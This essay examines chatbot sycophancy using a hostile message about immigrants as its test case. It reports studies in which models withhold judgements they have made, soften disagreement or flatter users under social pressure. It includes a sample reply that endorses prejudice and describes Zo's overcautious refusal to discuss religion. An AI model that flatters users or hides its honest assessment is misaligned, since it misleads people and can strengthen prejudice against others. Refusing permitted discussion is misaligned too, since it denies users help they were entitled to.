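Timoneda infers that developers decide where their systems stop adapting to the user, since all of the systems can adapt. The post about immigrants is a harder test than open Nazism because it contains no slur and half of it is about housing and doctors. In the experiment, DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but they had already leaned towards the user in their replies to the small talk that came first.

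### Sycophancy that remains

Models can often spot a fault that they don't mention to the person responsible. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Models that judged a poster to be in the wrong often left that judgement out of their replies. When replying to opinions, Llama softened 46.8 percent of its disagreements into partial disagreement and turned 39.5 percent of its mixed verdicts into agreement. Because the models had already made these judgements, a more capable model won't necessarily be more candid.

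Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, studied replies that offer comfort in place of help. They wrote 230 requests for advice and scored the replies of 18 models by mentally deleting every purely supportive sentence and checking whether a useful answer remained. On requests that contained an awkward obstacle, such as a missed deadline, comfort had replaced help in 17 percent of GPT-4o's replies and in none of GPT-5.4's. For the smaller versions of the two models, the figures were 32.3 and 2.3 percent.

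Flattery is a separate problem that has been harder to fix. In a smaller test with eight models, Ariel and Laban varied how complicated the request was and how much social pressure the user applied.

| Request | Social pressure | Sycophantic replies (%) | Replies in which warmth replaced substance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Low | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple | High | 66.2 | 2.5 |
| Complicated | Low | 35.0 | 7.5 |
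| Complicated | High | 83.8 | 7.5 |

Another model, GPT-4.1, scored most of these replies, so the percentages are rough, but pressure clearly made the replies more flattering without displacing the advice. A chatbot could therefore tell the person who posted about immigrants how to register with another surgery, and also agree with them about who is to blame for the queue.

Results may also depend on how people access a model, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports. Timoneda used the companies' programming interfaces for GPT, Claude and Grok, and the apps may behave differently.

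### One hostile message, three replies

A message to a chatbot is private, so the immigrant family and the other neighbours won't see the answer unless the sender shares it. They do have to live with what the sender does next, which may include posting a screenshot. Here is a curt refusal:

> I can't help with messages that demean people because of where they come from.

The sender learns that the machine rejected the message, but gets no answer about flats or doctors and no reason to doubt the accusation. Someone who already thinks that nobody listens may take this as proof, and people resist when they feel pushed. The reply neither insults nor defends the family. A bystander who sees the screenshot learns that the company disapproves of such talk, which has some value, though the sender may be sharing it as a joke. A refusal would be right if the sender had asked for help writing a leaflet.

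Crude refusals can also hurt the people they should protect. Cuadra and colleagues describe Zo, a Microsoft chatbot designed to avoid controversial subjects. It sympathised when a user said they got bullied, but when a user said they got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion.

A warm agreement might read like this:

> I'm so sorry. It's painful to watch the town you love change, and it makes sense to feel let down when people take and give nothing back. Trust your instincts. You're not alone in this.

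The sender would probably like this reply best. It follows the usual template of sympathy, validation, paraphrase and encouragement, and each step makes him more certain. "When people take and give nothing back" repeats his accusation as fact, and "trust your instincts" tells him to act on a prejudice. The family now has a neighbour who is more confident in that prejudice, and a bystander who sees a screenshot sees a supposedly neutral machine taking his side. A filter for hateful words would probably let the reply through because it contains no slur.

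The third reply recognises the grievance and disputes the generalisation:

> It's maddening not to be able to find a flat or see a doctor. I don't know what's causing that in your town, but a shortage of homes or doctors would hurt newcomers too. Nothing you've told me shows that immigrants can't be trusted around your things. Did something happen?

The sender gets sympathy for the shortage, a different explanation to consider and a question to answer. If he replies that someone stole his bicycle, the chatbot can express sympathy and still point out that one theft is little evidence about everyone else who moved to the town. The original reply also challenges an accusation against the family in a conversation they could not have joined. Even if the sender cropped a screenshot to one sentence, a bystander would find nothing in it to use against them. Writers and developers can check a reply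 by reading each sentence alone and asking whether it would still be true and fair.

No experiment has compared these three replies, and the third could easily fail. Llama's public replies on X took a similar approach and led to no more deletions than not replying. But someone who types to a chatbot has chosen the conversation and can answer back, like the people whom GPT-4 Turbo talked out of some of their conspiracy beliefs. Facts were the main reason those people changed their minds, so the sentence about homes and doctors probably matters more than the sympathetic opening.

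### Whether kindness to the sender slights the target

Some people would object to the first sentence of the third reply because the immigrant family can't get a doctor's appointment either, and they also have to put up with their neighbour's contempt. On this view, a chatbot that begins by comforting the neighbour rewards him for complaining in a hateful way and treats his inconvenience as the main injury. GPT-3.5 showed where this can lead when it responded with equal warmth to Muslim and anti-Muslim users, treating a faith and hatred of that faith as personal traits that both deserved encouragement.

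The objection is strongest for public replies, because the family will read them. In a private chat the family doesn't see the sympathy, and the chatbot can spend an hour with the sender without having less patience for them. The sender's beliefs after the chat are more likely to harm the family than the chatbot's tone toward him.

Whether a warm reply endorses something harmful depends on what it sympathises with. A reply that calls a full surgery maddening doesn't slight the neighbours the sender blames, since they would say the same. Praising an anti-Muslim user's courage does slight Muslims, because the praise extends to his hostility. *Computer says "No"* (2022) draws on Paul Bloom's case against empathy to suggest that chatbots should perhaps not imitate human empathy at all, and should practise "rational compassion" instead. Such a reply to the sender would aim to help him find a doctor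 and stop blaming his neighbours, without joining in his anger.

Refusing all warmth can also do harm. The young Nazi in Cuadra's test was describing despair, and he might have been in danger whatever his opinions were. GPT-3.5 gave a better answer without the empathy instruction, both for him and for the people he despised, because it took his unhappiness seriously and still told him Nazism was wrong.

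### What the labs ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version. Under these rules, the model should avoid hateful content directed at protected groups, and should not engage in abuse or contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence. The rules cover what the model writes, so they would exclude the warm agreement, but the curt refusal and the third reply would both satisfy them.

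Other parts of the same version favour the third reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, OpenAI moved its models away from extreme caution on sensitive subjects. It wanted them to look for the truth with the user, take clear stances on issues such as disinformation, and be less sycophantic.

Anthropic relies more on describing a character, and *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. The document has final authority over Anthropic's other guidance and training. Its ban on white lies would rule out comforting a bereaved person by agreeing with something false. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that saying something hard to hear, without being harsh, is a way of caring for someone. When people disclose distress, Anthropic wants Claude to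 respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI.

The two companies want much the same reply to the post about immigrants, and differ mainly in how they try to get it. Outsiders can check a list of prohibitions more easily than a description of character. A description may work better for a message that mixes a real complaint with a slander, which no short rule covers, but it leaves more to the model's judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

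The models' measured behaviour differs more than the companies' documents do. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, GPT-5.5 declined to give its own view in 7 percent of answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 92 percent. Claude took a position more often with strongly conservative users (35 percent of answers) than with anyone else, although both companies say they want to be neutral. xAI's leadership has presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considers too "woke", and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

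This kind of reticence is reasonable for one part of the immigrant message, the political question of whether the town should take fewer newcomers. But if a chatbot also says "there are different views on this" about whether you can trust immigrants around your things, it treats a slander as a legitimate opinion.

Timoneda suggests that developers publish, with each new release, how their model treats different kinds of user on a contested subject, a settled one and a trivial one. A message that combines a real grievance with a hateful generalisation would be a good addition, since a model could pass the other tests and still agree with the generalisation.
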